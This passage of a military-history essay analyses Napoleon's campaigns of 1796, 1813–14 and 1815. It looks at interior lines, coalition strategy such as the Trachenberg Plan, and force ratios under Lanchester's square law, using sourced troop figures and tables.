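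The troop totals are uncertain enough to change the answer. History of War's *Napoleon's Campaign in Italy, 1796-97* puts the French at 37,000 to 47,000. Napoleon & Empire, a history website, describes the allied numbers as largely theoretical because so many men were sick. Some estimates put the two allied armies at 21,000 and 28,000, and 35,000 French would have been enough against those. The overall ratio of allied to French troops was therefore between about 1.3 and 1.6, with the threshold in between.

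### Six days in the mountains

Bonaparte planned to attack through the pass behind Savona, which led to Carcare, a small town where the Austrian and Piedmontese zones met. He set the attack for 15 April, but Beaulieu moved first.

On 10 April, about 5,000 French under Jean-Baptiste Cervoni were alone at Voltri, near Genoa. According to the writer Dana Lombardy, they were there to press neutral Genoa for money and provisions, and got little. Beaulieu expected André Masséna, one of Bonaparte's senior generals, to march to their aid, which would let a second Austrian column take Savona behind him. Two Austrian forces of 3,200 and 4,000 attacked Cervoni (Rodriguez says 9,000 in all). He held until evening, then slipped away along the coast.

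On 11 April, the second Austrian column, under Eugène Argenteau, came over the mountains a day late. Rodriguez puts Argenteau's force at 10,000 men, but only about 4,000 of them attacked the hill of Monte Legino, where between 1,200 and 2,000 French soldiers held earthworks. The Austrians had built these the year before, according to History of War's *Battle of Montenotte, 12 April 1796*. They attacked all day and failed to take the hill.

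Beaulieu had now divided the Austrians as well, with 9,000 men on the coast, 10,000 under Argenteau and 16,000 elsewhere. The allies were now in four parts rather than two, and on Rodriguez's figures about 33,000 French could have beaten them in turn. Bonaparte saw that Beaulieu and Argenteau could not help each other. That afternoon he ordered Amédée Laharpe to Monte Legino with 7,000 men and Masséna around Argenteau's flank with 9,000. He also ordered Pierre Augereau to march on Cairo, just north of Carcare, with 6,000 men to keep the Piedmontese away.

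At daybreak on 12 April, Laharpe attacked Argenteau's force at Montenotte from the front while Masséna came in from the west, and the Austrians broke. Rodriguez gives the French 17,200 men against fewer than 5,000, or about 3.4 to 1, while HistoryNet gives them 9,000 against 6,000, or 1.5 to 1. The larger French figure is the sum of Laharpe's 7,000, Masséna's 9,000 and the 1,200 on the hill, so it probably counts everyone Bonaparte sent rather than everyone who fought. Estimates of the Austrian loss run from 1,000 to 3,500. Beaulieu, still on the coast, heard the guns, but according to History of War he didn't learn of the defeat until the next day. The nearest Piedmontese, at Millesimo, did not move.

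On 13 April, Augereau turned west with about 9,000 men and, at Millesimo, drove back some 4,000 under Giovanni Provera, an Austrian general serving with Colli. Provera took about 1,000 of his men into a ruined castle at Cosseria. Bonaparte could have gone around it, but he ordered several assaults, which lost him many men and took up the rest of the day. Provera surrendered the next morning because he had run out of water and ammunition.

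On 14 April Bonaparte turned north against the Austrians at Dego. Rodriguez gives him 18,000 men against 4,000, the most lopsided fight of the campaign, and the French captured most of the defenders. Rodriguez's account of Dego ends there, but at dawn on the 15th an Austrian brigade of about four battalions under Josef Vukassovich caught the French looting the town and routed them. Bonaparte had already sent Laharpe back towards Carcare, seven miles away, and had to recall him. The French needed several hours and a hard fight to retake Dego. Vukassovich should have joined the 4,000 defenders on the 14th, but Beaulieu's order was so badly written that he arrived a day late, after most of them had been captured.

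For the four days from Montenotte to Dego, Napoleon & Empire's *Battle of Montenotte* counts 20,000 French and about 25,000 allies, and puts the French loss at around 5,000. Rodriguez thinks Beaulieu had lost 10,000 by then. The French were outnumbered in the area as a whole but had local superiority in each of the main fights.

### Piedmont leaves the war

Bonaparte now left a containing force: Laharpe, with part of his division, to watch the Austrians, and a brigade at Cairo to guard the road to Savona. The rest of the army went west after Colli.

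The pursuit started badly. On 16 April 6,000 Piedmontese in a strong position at Ceva beat off an attack by about 8,000 men under Augereau. Colli withdrew anyway, because another French division, under Jean Sérurier, was approaching from the south and might have got behind him. On the 19th the French tried again at the Corsaglia river, which Colli held with 8,000 men. High water stopped Augereau. Sérurier's division, about 7,000 strong at the start of the campaign, fought its way across, but the hungry soldiers scattered to look for food and plunder, and Colli threw them back. Bonaparte brought up Masséna, but Colli slipped away by night before the combined attack.

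The French caught him at Mondovì on 21 April, before he had finished arranging his troops. Rodriguez estimates that Bonaparte had 30,000 men against 20,000 at this stage of the campaign. A lower count for the battle gives 17,500 against 13,000, which is almost the same ratio.

| Date | Fight | French | Allies | French to allied ratio | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 April | Voltri | 5,000 | 7,200 to 9,000 | 0.6 to 0.7 | French withdrew |
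| 11 April | Monte Legino | 1,200 to 2,000 | about 4,000 | 0.3 to 0.5 | French held |
| 12 April | Montenotte | 9,000 to 17,200 | under 5,000 to 6,000 | 1.5 to 3.4 | French won |
| 13 April | Millesimo | 9,000 | 4,000 | 2.3 | French won |
| 14 April | Dego | 18,000 | 4,000 | 4.5 | French won |
| 16 April | Ceva | 8,000 | 6,000 | 1.3 | French repulsed |
| 19 April | Corsaglia | about 7,000 | 8,000 | 0.9 | French repulsed |
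| 21 April | Mondovì | 17,500 to 30,000 | 13,000 to 20,000 | 1.3 to 1.5 | French won |

Bonaparte had the larger force in every attack he won, but a slightly larger force was not enough against troops in a good position. The Piedmontese stopped him twice in four days when he attacked with one division at a time.

Colli asked for an armistice on 23 April. Bonaparte kept advancing while they negotiated, and by the 25th his divisions held Fossano, Cherasco and Alba, within reach of Turin. The two sides signed the armistice at Cherasco on the 28th. It gave the French the fortresses of Cuneo, Ceva and Tortona, along with supplies and the right to march through the country.

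Piedmont still had an army. Colli had lost about 1,600 men at Mondovì, a small part of his force on either count, and another Piedmontese army of about 20,000, facing a separate French army in the Alps, had taken no part in the campaign. In Lanchester's equations, a side in this position would keep fighting. King Victor Amadeus III stopped because the French were close to his capital and the Austrians had not come. Rodriguez says Bonaparte had judged beforehand that the Piedmontese were tired of the war. The French government had told Bonaparte to strike mainly at the Austrians and go easy on Piedmont, hoping to coax it out of the alliance. He struck mainly at Piedmont instead, and in less than three weeks he got the result his government wanted.

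The armistice also damaged the Austrians directly. A secret clause let the French cross the river Po at Valenza. According to Rodriguez, the Piedmontese told Beaulieu about the clause in confidence, and he gathered his army to meet the crossing. Bonaparte instead marched along the south bank and crossed on 7 May at Piacenza, some sixty miles to the east.

### Why the allies did not combine

Beaulieu had foreseen that Bonaparte might push between the two allied armies. He wrote to Colli that Bonaparte would not dare, because he would find himself "in the jaws of a nutcracker". To trap him, the allies had to act together, but the Piedmontese depended on Turin and the Austrians on roads running back to Milan and Mantua. When the French broke through the middle, each army fell back to protect its own base, and the two moved further apart.

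Their governments also distrusted each other. The Austrians suspected that Piedmont wanted to leave the alliance and perhaps change sides, so they secretly instructed Beaulieu not to rely fully on Colli, and Beaulieu did not tell Colli all his plans. Colli had wanted the Austrians to stand closer to him. Napoleon & Empire describes the two generals as almost completely unable to cooperate.

Spurs run north from the main range, so it was easier to move between the French and the Po than between Colli and Beaulieu. Rodriguez writes that 38 miles of rugged country separated the two allied armies after Montenotte, and that Bonaparte expected to have at least four days to deal with the Piedmontese even if the Austrians came to help. Four days is therefore a fair estimate of how long the allies needed to combine.

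Six days passed between the end of the fighting at Dego and the battle of Mondovì, so Beaulieu might have reached Colli in time if he had set out at once. According to Rodriguez, he started on 24 April, three days after Mondovì and a day after Colli had asked for terms. The early defeats had convinced him that the French greatly outnumbered him, and he spent the crucial week collecting his army at Acqui to protect the way to Lombardy. Distance can't explain the delay, since the march would have taken only a few days. Beaulieu started too late because the allies' cohesion was low, and the first French victories had lowered it further.

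### Castiglione: giving up a siege

By June Bonaparte had driven the Austrians out of most of northern Italy and was besieging Mantua, their last great fortress there. Dagobert von Wurmser, Beaulieu's successor, came south in late July to relieve it. Rodriguez puts his army at 50,000 men, with another 13,000 in the Mantua garrison, against 42,000 French. On those figures the Austrians outnumbered the French 1.2 to 1, or 1.5 to 1 with the garrison.

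Wurmser had to cross the Alps by valleys too narrow for a single large army. He led 24,000 men down the Adige, east of Lake Garda, and sent Peter Quasdanovich with 18,000 down the west side, while 5,000 more made a diversion further east. The lake kept the main columns apart, but for two days this did the Austrians little apparent harm. On 29 July Quasdanovich took Brescia, which cut the French road to Milan, and Wurmser pushed Masséna's outposts down the Adige. Bonaparte thought everything lost and planned a major retreat.

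On the 30th Bonaparte ordered Sérurier to abandon the siege of Mantua. Leaving Sérurier's 8,000 men there would have been wasteful and dangerous, because Wurmser was heading straight for the city and they would have been caught between his 24,000 men and the garrison's 13,000. By that evening the whole French army was west of the river Mincio. Bonaparte had accepted the risk that the garrison would attack him from behind.

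Bonaparte attacked Quasdanovich first. The divisions he sent had 25,000 men at full strength and outnumbered Quasdanovich's force by at most 1.4 to 1. On 31 July they retook Salò and drove the Austrians back from Lonato. Augereau reopened the Milan road at Brescia the next day.

Wurmser was meanwhile at Valeggio on the Mincio on 31 July, about a day's march from the fighting, but did not begin to cross in force until 2 August. History of War says he entered Mantua that day and blames the detour for his defeat. The delay that saved the French was mostly Wurmser's own doing, because the force that Bonaparte had left to contain him gave up Castiglione after slight resistance. Bonaparte dismissed its commander in front of his men.

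On 3 August the French broke one of Quasdanovich's corps at Lonato and forced it to surrender, while Augereau held off Wurmser's leading troops. Quasdanovich tried to break through to Wurmser, failed, and retreated. This left Bonaparte free to concentrate on Wurmser, whom he fought at Castiglione on the 5th. The French were outnumbered when the battle began, and their first attacks were meant only to hold Wurmser in place until others arrived. Despinoy's division marched in from Brescia, and Sérurier's, now under Pascal Fiorella, came up from the south towards Wurmser's rear. The divisions that Bonaparte called in had numbered up to 37,000 a week earlier, so he outnumbered Wurmser by about 1.5 to 1 at best. Wurmser retreated before the French could trap him.

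Bonaparte used his interior lines to gather his army, then attacked from several directions, as a surrounding army would. Mao Zedong, whom Rodriguez also discusses, later recommended this combination and called it "exterior-line operations within interior-line operations".

The Austrians had lost 16,000 men in nine days, but the French siege of Mantua had failed. The French had left their heavy siege guns behind there, so when they returned they could only blockade the city and try to starve it into surrender. Mantua held out until 2 February 1797, nearly six months after Castiglione, and in that time Bonaparte had to defeat three more Austrian relief expeditions. The Piedmontese king had made peace after his army was beaten, but the Austrian government kept fighting after the defeat of one of its armies.

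### A near failure and a clean success

In September Wurmser's second attempt ended with him and about 12,000 men trapped inside Mantua. The November attempt came closest to succeeding. By History of War's figures, Joseph Alvinczy had 27,000 to 30,000 men coming from the east and Paul Davidovich 17,000 to 20,000 coming down the Adige, against 28,000 French in the field. Together the Austrians outnumbered the French by between 1.6 and 1.8 to one, well over the threshold. Alvinczy had also seen that he could divide his forces safely, because Bonaparte could bring only two of his three divisions against either army, and either army would outnumber those two.

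The Austrian plan nearly worked. Masséna and Augereau together had about 18,000 men, two-thirds as many as Alvinczy, who beat them at Caldiero on 12 November. Davidovich was then about fifteen miles away, but he took ten days to advance from Rivoli to the plain west of Verona. In that time Bonaparte crossed the Adige behind Alvinczy and threatened his only line of retreat. Alvinczy withdrew on 17 November after three days of fighting at Arcole, the same day that Davidovich finally broke through. The central position had given Bonaparte time but no local superiority, and he needed swampy ground and a slow opponent to make up for his lack of numbers.

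January 1797 was a better example of the method. Alvinczy attacked 10,000 French at Rivoli with 28,000 men, while Provera advanced on Mantua from the east with a separate force. Bonaparte committed reinforcements, including Masséna's division, as they arrived through the morning of the 14th, and won. He and Masséna then hurried south with that division and caught Provera outside Mantua on the 16th, so it fought both Austrian armies within three days.

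### Was the central position planned?

In the usual account of April 1796, Bonaparte carried out a plan he had made beforehand. In Rodriguez's version, he studied maps and intelligence reports, identified Carcare as the weak link between the Austrian and Piedmontese armies, and planned to split them there. He would hold off the Austrians with a detachment near Dego, beat the Piedmontese, and then turn his whole force on the Austrians.

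The 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* objects that Bonaparte did not go to Carcare to gain interior lines, and that he misjudged where the enemy was.

Bonaparte probably improvised more than Rodriguez's account suggests. Rodriguez himself notes that of the five passes over the mountains, only the one behind Savona could take the army's guns and wagons. That pass led to Carcare, so Bonaparte had a reason to go there wherever the Austrians and Piedmontese were. His later movements suggest that he was learning about the enemy as he went. He turned west on the 13th, north on the 14th and west again that evening, and lost Dego the next morning to a brigade he did not know was coming. On the 16th he sent Laharpe to Sassello to find out where Beaulieu had gone. Rodriguez's monograph is meant to show American officers how to use interior lines, and it sorts the campaign into phases that the historian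 David Chandler had found in Napoleon's generalship, which would make any campaign look more deliberate.

The story that Bonaparte lured Beaulieu to Voltri is weaker still. History of War presents the brigade there as bait, along with a request to Genoa for passage that Bonaparte expected the Genoese to refuse and report to the Austrians. But Rodriguez, who is not trying to make Bonaparte look less clever, calls Beaulieu's move unexpected and says it deprived the French of surprise and forced them to start four days early.

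But Bonaparte probably did intend to separate the allies, even though he probably had a poor idea of where the Austrians were while he was doing it. The plan for 15 April already had the main force going through Carcare while Sérurier threatened the Piedmontese at Ceva. The orders of 11 April kept to the same outline and sent Augereau between Argenteau and Colli. Attacking Piedmont first, against the general direction of his instructions, also makes most sense if he wanted to split the alliance. Beaulieu's remark about the nutcracker shows that both sides were familiar with the idea, although Jomini, who would later develop the theory behind it, was only seventeen.

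The central position around Mantua owed even less to planning. By Rodriguez's account, the Austrians chose the routes and Bonaparte spent the first two days expecting to lose, though Rodriguez also describes him as "shaping the battlefield" there. Clausewitz sometimes criticized how Bonaparte used the central position in the autumn fighting, according to *Napoleon's 1796 Italian Campaign*, the New York Journal of Books' review of Clausewitz's history of the campaign.

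If the Britannica is right about Bonaparte's mistakes, interior lines helped him more than the simplified account suggests, because they limited the damage those mistakes did. When he was wrong about Dego, Laharpe was a few miles away and the French retook the town the same day. Beaulieu, by contrast, had his army strung out across a mountain range when he misjudged Voltri, and he needed a day to learn that he had lost a battle.

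## Germany and France, 1813–1814: how a coalition learned to answer

By the summer of 1813, Napoleon's enemies had been losing to him, on and off, for seventeen years. He had lost most of an army in Russia the year before, but by the spring he had assembled another 400,000 men and beaten the Russians and Prussians at Lützen and Bautzen. In a month he drove them more than 200 miles, from the Saale to the Oder. Leggiere (2015) argues in *Trachenberg and Reichenbach* that the Russian and Prussian governments understood they needed an unconventional plan, not just closer cooperation. An armistice from 4 June to mid-August gave them time to find one, and gave Austria time to train recruits and join them.

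With Austria, the allies would outnumber the French, though not by much. Sked, in *Austria, Prussia and the Wars of Liberation, 1813-1814*, counts 570,000 allied combatants against 410,000, or 1.39 to 1, and lower estimates put the ratio nearer 1.2. The allies planned to use three main armies. Both ratios were well below 1.73, the square-law limit for defeating an enemy in three equal parts one at a time. Napoleon could therefore expect to win if he could bring most of his men against each allied army separately.

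### The rules agreed at Trachenberg

Tsar Alexander I, King Frederick William III of Prussia and Bernadotte, a former French marshal who was now Crown Prince of Sweden, met at Trachenberg castle in Silesia from 9 to 12 July. The Austrian Prince Schwarzenberg was to command the largest army, in Bohemia. The Prussian general Blücher would have about 105,000 men in Silesia. Bernadotte would command in the north. According to the military history blog Weapons and Warfare, his allies promised him enough troops to make up an army of 132,000.

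The final Trachenberg Plan had four rules. If Napoleon attacked one of the three armies, it would retreat. The other two would then advance against his flanks, rear and supply lines. Any army that met one of his marshals without him was free to fight. All three would make for the enemy's camp, wherever it was. History of War's *Trachenberg Plan, 12 July 1813* stresses this last rule, because Napoleon's earlier opponents had often marched on a place and left his army intact.

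Several people later claimed to have thought of the plan, including Bernadotte, the Prussian Hermann von Boyen and Karl von Toll, a general in the Russian service. Sked credits Joseph Radetzky, Schwarzenberg's chief of staff, who submitted a draft on 7 July, before the Trachenberg meeting began. Sked is openly making a case for Austria, and nobody has found the original of Radetzky's plan. But he and History of War agree that the version drawn up at Trachenberg was bolder and required only Blücher to avoid a major battle, while the Austrians wanted all three armies to avoid Napoleon. Russia and Prussia accepted the Austrian position at Reichenbach on 19 July, apparently without argument, because they needed Austria in the war.

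Nobody could enforce the rules. Schwarzenberg was commander-in-chief, but the three monarchs travelled with his headquarters, each with his own military advisers, and Alexander wanted the command for himself. Schwarzenberg got his way in nine of 17 councils of war. He complained to his emperor that Barclay de Tolly, the Russian commander, passed on his orders so late or in such contradictory form that he could not rely on the troops under him. When Russian commanders explained the plan to Blücher, he refused to consider retreating.

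### Why withdrawing cancels interior lines

The earlier example of the straight road shows how the plan could work. Blue is 30 miles from each Red army, and every army covers 15 miles a day. Blue marches west as before, but this time the western army retreats at the same speed, so he never reaches it. After two days the eastern army has reached his starting point and is among his supplies. When he turns back, the eastern army retreats and the western one follows him. After four days, all three armies have marched 60 miles and are back where they began, without having fought.

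The Red armies are as tired as Blue, so this helps them only if delay favors them. They also need room to retreat. In 1796 the Piedmontese could not retreat far without exposing Turin, whereas Blücher had most of Silesia behind him.

The rules also suited allies who did not obey one another. Once a commander found out whether Napoleon was in front of him, he knew what to do without waiting for orders from Schwarzenberg. He could also predict roughly what the others would do. Because Napoleon could be in only one place, at least one commander was always free to attack.

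### Dresden and the marshals

When the armistice ended, Napoleon at first waited for the allies to move, which the plan had not allowed for. He soon went east after Blücher, who, despite his earlier refusal, retreated to his starting point. The Austrian historian Walther Heydendorff, whom Sked quotes, writes that nearly all of Blücher's Prussian militia scattered during the August retreats. Most of them were barefoot, and some had only pikes.

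With Napoleon in the east, the Army of Bohemia advanced on Dresden, his main base in Saxony. He hurried back, and the allies fought him on 26 and 27 August instead of withdrawing. They had 200,000 to 215,000 men against 100,000 to 135,000, but they were defeated. They lost about 38,000 men, and the French lost 10,000. History of War considers this the closest Napoleon came to a decisive victory in the campaign. According to Sked, the Russian commanders refused to follow Schwarzenberg's orders during the battle. Jomini, the theorist of interior lines, had changed sides and was advising the Tsar. One Prussian staff officer recalled that Jomini's advice at Dresden was so poor that nobody listened to him again.

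Napoleon's subordinates did badly in the same week. On 23 August the Prussian general Bülow, with 32,000 men of the Army of the North, beat 18,000 French and Saxons at Grossbeeren and stopped an advance on Berlin. Once Napoleon had gone, Blücher turned round and beat Marshal Macdonald at the Katzbach on the 26th. General Vandamme, pursuing the army that had lost at Dresden, ran into superior numbers at Kulm on the 29th and 30th and lost most of his corps. A week later Marshal Ney led a second advance on Berlin and lost at Dennewitz.

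In eight days at the end of August, the allies had lost to Napoleon once and beaten his subordinates three times. Their numerical advantage was about as large at Dresden, where they lost, as at Grossbeeren, where they won, so numbers alone do not explain the difference. Another reason the plan succeeded is that Napoleon's army was divided. In 1796 his divisions had usually been within a day or two's march of him, but in 1813 he had to leave whole armies under other men, and the allies could defeat these isolated armies in detail. Jomini's doubts about using the central position with very large armies fit this campaign well.

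The allies kept to their plan after the defeat at Dresden. On 9 September, Austria, Prussia and Russia signed an alliance at Teplitz and, according to History of War's *Treaty of Teplitz, 9 September 1813*, reaffirmed their agreement to avoid battle with Napoleon when he commanded in person. Radetzky wrote a few days later that the armies should stay apart, because together they would be "a helpless colossus".

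### Leipzig

*War of Liberation 1813* (Rickard, 2017) describes how Napoleon spent much of the autumn returning to help Macdonald against Blücher. Each time, Blücher withdrew. In early October Blücher marched north-west, crossed the Elbe and joined Bernadotte, while Schwarzenberg came up from the south. Napoleon now had enemies on both sides of him at Leipzig and little room left to move between them.

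On 16 October Napoleon tried to break Schwarzenberg's army south of Leipzig, while Blücher attacked from the north. He failed, and by the 18th Bernadotte and a Russian reserve army had arrived. Over the four days of the battle, 361,000 allies faced 202,000 French. The allies lost 54,000 men and the French 60,000. The French therefore lost about 1.1 men for every allied soldier lost, when under the square law they should have lost about 1.8, but the battle still drove Napoleon out of Germany.

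The allies had concentrated their forces against Napoleon, as he usually did against his opponents. Their advantage was only 1.39 to 1 in the war as a whole, on Sked's figures, but 1.8 to 1 at Leipzig. Many of the French troops absent from the battle were in fortresses. George Cathcart, a British officer who was with the main allied army, estimates in *The War in Russia and Germany in 1812 and 1813* (1850) that Napoleon left at least 80,000 men along the Elbe between Dresden and Hamburg, though many were sick or wounded and some were Danes. The Dresden garrison alone had more than 35,000 men when it surrendered. If that garrison had been at Leipzig, Napoleon would have faced odds of about 1.5 to 1.

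Napoleon was also losing his German allies. Bavaria had changed sides shortly before the battle of Leipzig, after the Austrian foreign minister, Metternich, promised its king full independence. Saxon and Württemberg troops went over to the coalition during the battle.

The plan had always ended with the three armies meeting at the enemy's camp, and Blücher was following it when he joined Bernadotte on the Elbe. History of War nonetheless says that the last stage hardly followed the plan, because Blücher was pressing for a general battle sooner than Radetzky wanted. Prussian critics, including Clausewitz, objected that the allies had enough men to seek a decisive battle from the start, but their case is weak because the allies tried that at Dresden and lost.

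The Bavarians soon broke the rule. At Hanau, on 30 October, their general Wrede blocked Napoleon's road home with about 30,000 men against some 60,000 French. Cathcart calls this gallant but rash. Napoleon drove Wrede aside and crossed the Rhine three days later.

### Six days in February

The allies took much the same rules into France in January 1814. They would fight only when the enemy had divided his forces or when they clearly outnumbered him, and if Napoleon turned on one army it would retreat while the others advanced. They now had two main armies, which beat Napoleon together at La Rothière on 1 February and then separated. Schwarzenberg followed the Seine towards Paris, while Blücher took the valley of the Marne. They agreed that neither would lose sight of Napoleon.

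Blücher's staff ignored this. His army, 50,000 to 56,000 strong by most counts, was strung out along the road in separate corps. It had also deliberately stopped communicating with Schwarzenberg, and Blücher's chief of staff, Gneisenau, later admitted to Clausewitz that he had given in to a request to do so. Radetzky wrote that he did not know what Blücher intended. On 10 February Napoleon came up from the south with about 30,000 men and moved in between the corps.

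| Date | Fight | French | Allies | French to allied ratio | French losses | Allied losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February | Champaubert | 5,000 to 15,000 | 3,700 to 5,000 | 1.0 to 4.1 | 200 to 600 | 2,400 to 4,000 |
| 11 February | Montmirail | 13,000 to 20,000 | 23,000 to 27,000 | 0.5 to 0.9 | about 2,000 | 3,700 to 4,000 |
| 12 February | Château-Thierry | 20,000 | 30,000 to 34,000 | 0.6 to 0.7 | 400 to 600 | 2,800 to 3,000 |
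| 14 February | Vauchamps | 10,000 | 21,500 | 0.5 | 600 | 9,000 to 10,000 |
| 17 February | Mormant | 18,000 to 20,000 | 4,300 to 9,000 | 2.0 to 4.7 | 600 to 800 | 2,400 to 3,100 |

At Champaubert Napoleon destroyed a small Russian corps under Olsufiev. He then turned west against Sacken's Russians and Yorck's Prussians, beat them at Montmirail and chased them across the Marne at Château-Thierry. On the 14th he went back east and beat Blücher himself at Vauchamps. Three days later he was more than forty miles away, attacking the advance guard of Schwarzenberg's army at Mormant.

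In three of the four fights against Blücher during these six days, the French appear to have had fewer men than their opponents, although historians often present the period as a model of defeat in detail. The allied figures somewhat overstate the French disadvantage. At Montmirail, Sacken's 18,000 did most of the fighting and only part of Yorck's corps came to help, so the two sides were closer to equal. At Château-Thierry the allies were trying to get away. Even so, the square law does not account for these results. It implies that an army of equal quality would have needed about 35,000 men to beat groups of 5,000, 27,000 and 21,500 in turn. Napoleon had at most 30,000 and lost fewer than 4,000 of them. Surprise, and enemies who were already retreating, helped him more than numbers did.

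Blücher's army lost about 15,000 men according to Sked. Other estimates go as high as 28,500, or about half of the army.

The two allied armies did not combine during the week between Champaubert and Mormant. They had agreed on a rule that should have protected them, but Blücher's corps commanders learned too late that Napoleon was coming, and Schwarzenberg's headquarters did not know enough about Blücher's position to help him. A rider could easily outpace a marching army, so ordinary messengers were fast enough, provided someone sent them. But Napoleon beat the first three corps in three days, so a warning that took even two days to arrive would have been of little use to them.

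### The treaty against a separate peace

The defeats caused panic at allied headquarters. Alexander, who had recently been threatening to leave the main army and march on Paris with Blücher, now demanded a ceasefire, and the allied sovereigns asked Napoleon for one. Napoleon had called the armistice of 1813 the stupidest decision of his life. He pretended to consider another while raising his terms at the peace conference at Châtillon.

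This may have been Napoleon's best chance in the campaign. His victory at Mondovì had led Piedmont to make a separate peace within a week, and in February 1814 the allies were again frightened and at odds with each other. Metternich threatened to stop the war that month because the Tsar wanted to put Bernadotte on the French throne. Napoleon might have split the coalition with a moderate offer. Sked thinks he would never have made one, because he believed the French would accept him only as long as he kept winning.

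Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia then strengthened their alliance at Chaumont with a treaty dated 1 March and signed on the 9th. Hansard, the British parliamentary record, printed its terms that May. Each power would keep 150,000 men in the field, not counting garrisons. None would negotiate with the enemy or sign a peace or truce without the others, and none would stop fighting until they had achieved their agreed aim. Britain would pay £5 million for 1814, divided equally among the other three, so any of them that deserted the alliance would risk losing about £1.7 million.

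The treaty made it much harder for Napoleon to remove one opponent at a time, as he had removed Piedmont. It came too late to explain why the coalition survived February, and it would not have prevented the request for a ceasefire, because the sovereigns made that request together. The allies' mixed armies also helped hold the coalition together. Nearly two-thirds of Blücher's men were Russians, and Schwarzenberg's army contained troops from all three eastern powers, so a government that wanted to leave would have had to pull its corps out of armies it shared with others.

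### From Vauchamps to Paris

On 22 February, at Troyes, Schwarzenberg persuaded the allies to return to the rule. His army retreated ahead of Napoleon, while Blücher went north to collect reinforcements. Blücher had lost at least a quarter of his men but had already rebuilt his army to 55,000. Three weeks after the losses, troops from the Netherlands had brought it to more than 100,000, about twice its original size.

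Napoleon could not replace his losses like that. At the start of the campaign he had about 71,000 men in north-eastern France, against allied forces that eventually reached at least 370,000. In the Six Days, Blücher lost about four men for each one Napoleon lost. If Napoleon had kept up that ratio until he had no army left, the allies would have lost about 284,000 men and still had 86,000.

In practice Napoleon could not keep this up. His army fought at least seven battles between 10 February and 9 March, and the later ones went worse. At Craonne on 7 March he took the battlefield but lost 5,400 to 8,000 men, against about 5,000 Russians. Two days later he attacked Blücher at Laon with roughly 48,000 men against 110,000, and failed. Blücher was ill, and Gneisenau, who had believed a prisoner's exaggerated account of French strength, called off the pursuit. The Silesian army then did nothing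 for a week. The allies had such a large advantage in numbers that they could miss this opportunity without losing the campaign.

Later in March, Napoleon ran into Schwarzenberg's main army at Arcis-sur-Aube, apparently thinking it was retreating, and had to withdraw. He then marched east to threaten the allies' supply lines and draw them away from Paris. Cutting communications had worked for him in 1796, but this time the allies intercepted his letters, pretended to follow him, and turned towards the capital with both armies. With Napoleon to the east, they faced only his marshals. Marmont and Mortier lost at Fère-Champenoise on 25 March and again outside Paris on the 30th, a little over six weeks after Vauchamps. Napoleon got back as far as Fontainebleau, where his marshals refused to go on fighting, and he abdicated on 6 April.

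## Belgium, 1815: the second army arrives

Napoleon returned to France from exile on Elba on 1 March 1815 and was back in power in Paris within three weeks. The allies declared him an outlaw and planned to invade France on 1 July, once the Austrian and Russian armies were ready. In June only two allied armies were close to France, both in Belgium: Blücher's Prussians in the east and the Duke of Wellington's mixed army of British, Dutch, Belgian and German troops in the west. Napoleon decided to attack them before the others arrived.

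Napoleon could not hope to destroy the whole coalition. Moran (2010), in an essay on Clausewitz's history of the campaign, counts at least half a million men converging on France. Moran argues that Napoleon wanted a victory big enough to frighten the allies into negotiating, as he had frightened Piedmont in 1796.

The two armies were quartered across an area about ninety miles long and thirty miles deep. They needed three days to gather around Charleroi, near where their quarters met, and six to gather on either flank. According to HistoryNet, Napoleon organised his army into two wings and a reserve so that one wing could hold off one opponent while the rest of the army attacked the other.

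### The advantage Napoleon needed

Ropes, in *The Campaign of Waterloo* (1893), counts 124,588 French against 120,954 Prussians and 93,717 men under Wellington, leaving out garrisons. By his count, the allies had 1.72 times as many men as the French. Other counts put the ratio between 1.6 and 1.9. His French total is probably about right, because Clausewitz, in *Strategic Overview of the Campaign* (translated 2010), gives 79,000 men for four of the French corps, and Ropes's figures for the same four come to 79,455.

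All these ratios are above √2, or 1.41. To beat Blücher and then Wellington with soldiers no better than theirs, Napoleon needed √(120,954² + 93,717²), or about 153,000 men, which was 28,000 more than he had. Even if he had kept the two armies completely apart, fighting Blücher to the finish would have left him about 30,000 men to face Wellington's 94,000.

The table shows how much more effective each French soldier had to be than an enemy soldier for the French army to break even. These figures, like the others below on the forces of 1815, are the author's own calculations.

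| How the French meet the allies | Advantage needed |
|---|---|
| Both armies together | 2.97 |
| Both armies, one after the other | 1.51 |
| Three Prussian corps, then the fourth, then Wellington | 1.15 |

The last row matters because Blücher's fourth corps, 31,000 men under Bülow, was around Liège, more than forty miles from the first battlefield, and missed the battle.

Napoleon had some reason to expect an advantage of this size. Ropes calls the French "by far the best of the three armies". Wellington thought his own army the poorest he had ever led, and relied only on his British troops and the King's German Legion, who together made up two-fifths of it. Callister (2024) is less impressed by the French army in *Why Napoleon's Makeshift Army Ultimately Lost the Most Famous Battle*, arguing that it looked formidable on paper but had only three months to form.

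The calculations also overstate the method's advantage because they assume the square law. The 1.51 in the table rises to 1.61 with an exponent of 1.5 and to 1.72 under the linear law.

### Across the Sambre

Firing began at about 4.30 a.m. on 15 June. The French drove back the Prussian outposts, crossed the river Sambre at Charleroi, and by evening stood between the two allied armies.

Blücher had already ordered his army, on the 14th, to gather at Sombreffe, eleven miles north-east of Charleroi. But his chief of staff, Gneisenau, did not explain the situation fully to Bülow, who disobeyed his orders and arrived too late.

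Wellington was in Brussels, about thirty miles north of Charleroi. He expected an attack further west, through Mons, which would have threatened his route to the sea. Figures in Bassford, Moran and Pedlow's *On Waterloo* (2010) show that couriers covered five or six miles an hour, so news from Charleroi took at least five or six hours to reach him. He heard of the attack that afternoon, and between 5 and 7 p.m. he sent his first orders, for his divisions to assemble in the direction of Nivelles. He did not settle on Quatre Bras, six miles further east, until the early hours of the 16th.

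Quatre Bras was the crossroads where the road from Charleroi to Brussels met the road linking the two allied armies. Some Dutch-Belgian officers held it on their own initiative. Ropes thinks that if they had strictly obeyed Wellington's orders, the French would have taken it unopposed.

Marshal Ney, who was supposed to take the crossroads, had joined the army at five o'clock that afternoon. Napoleon gave him command of the left wing at once, and Ney had to learn the names of his division commanders as he went. Historians still argue about whether Napoleon told him to seize Quatre Bras that evening.

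Historians also disagree about Sombreffe, which the French did not occupy on the 15th. Jomini thought Napoleon meant to take both Sombreffe and Quatre Bras on the first day to keep the allies apart. Ropes argues that Napoleon left Sombreffe unoccupied on purpose, because he wanted Blücher to advance and fight without Wellington. If Ropes is right, the plan was working well on the morning of the 16th.

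### Two battles and a wandering corps

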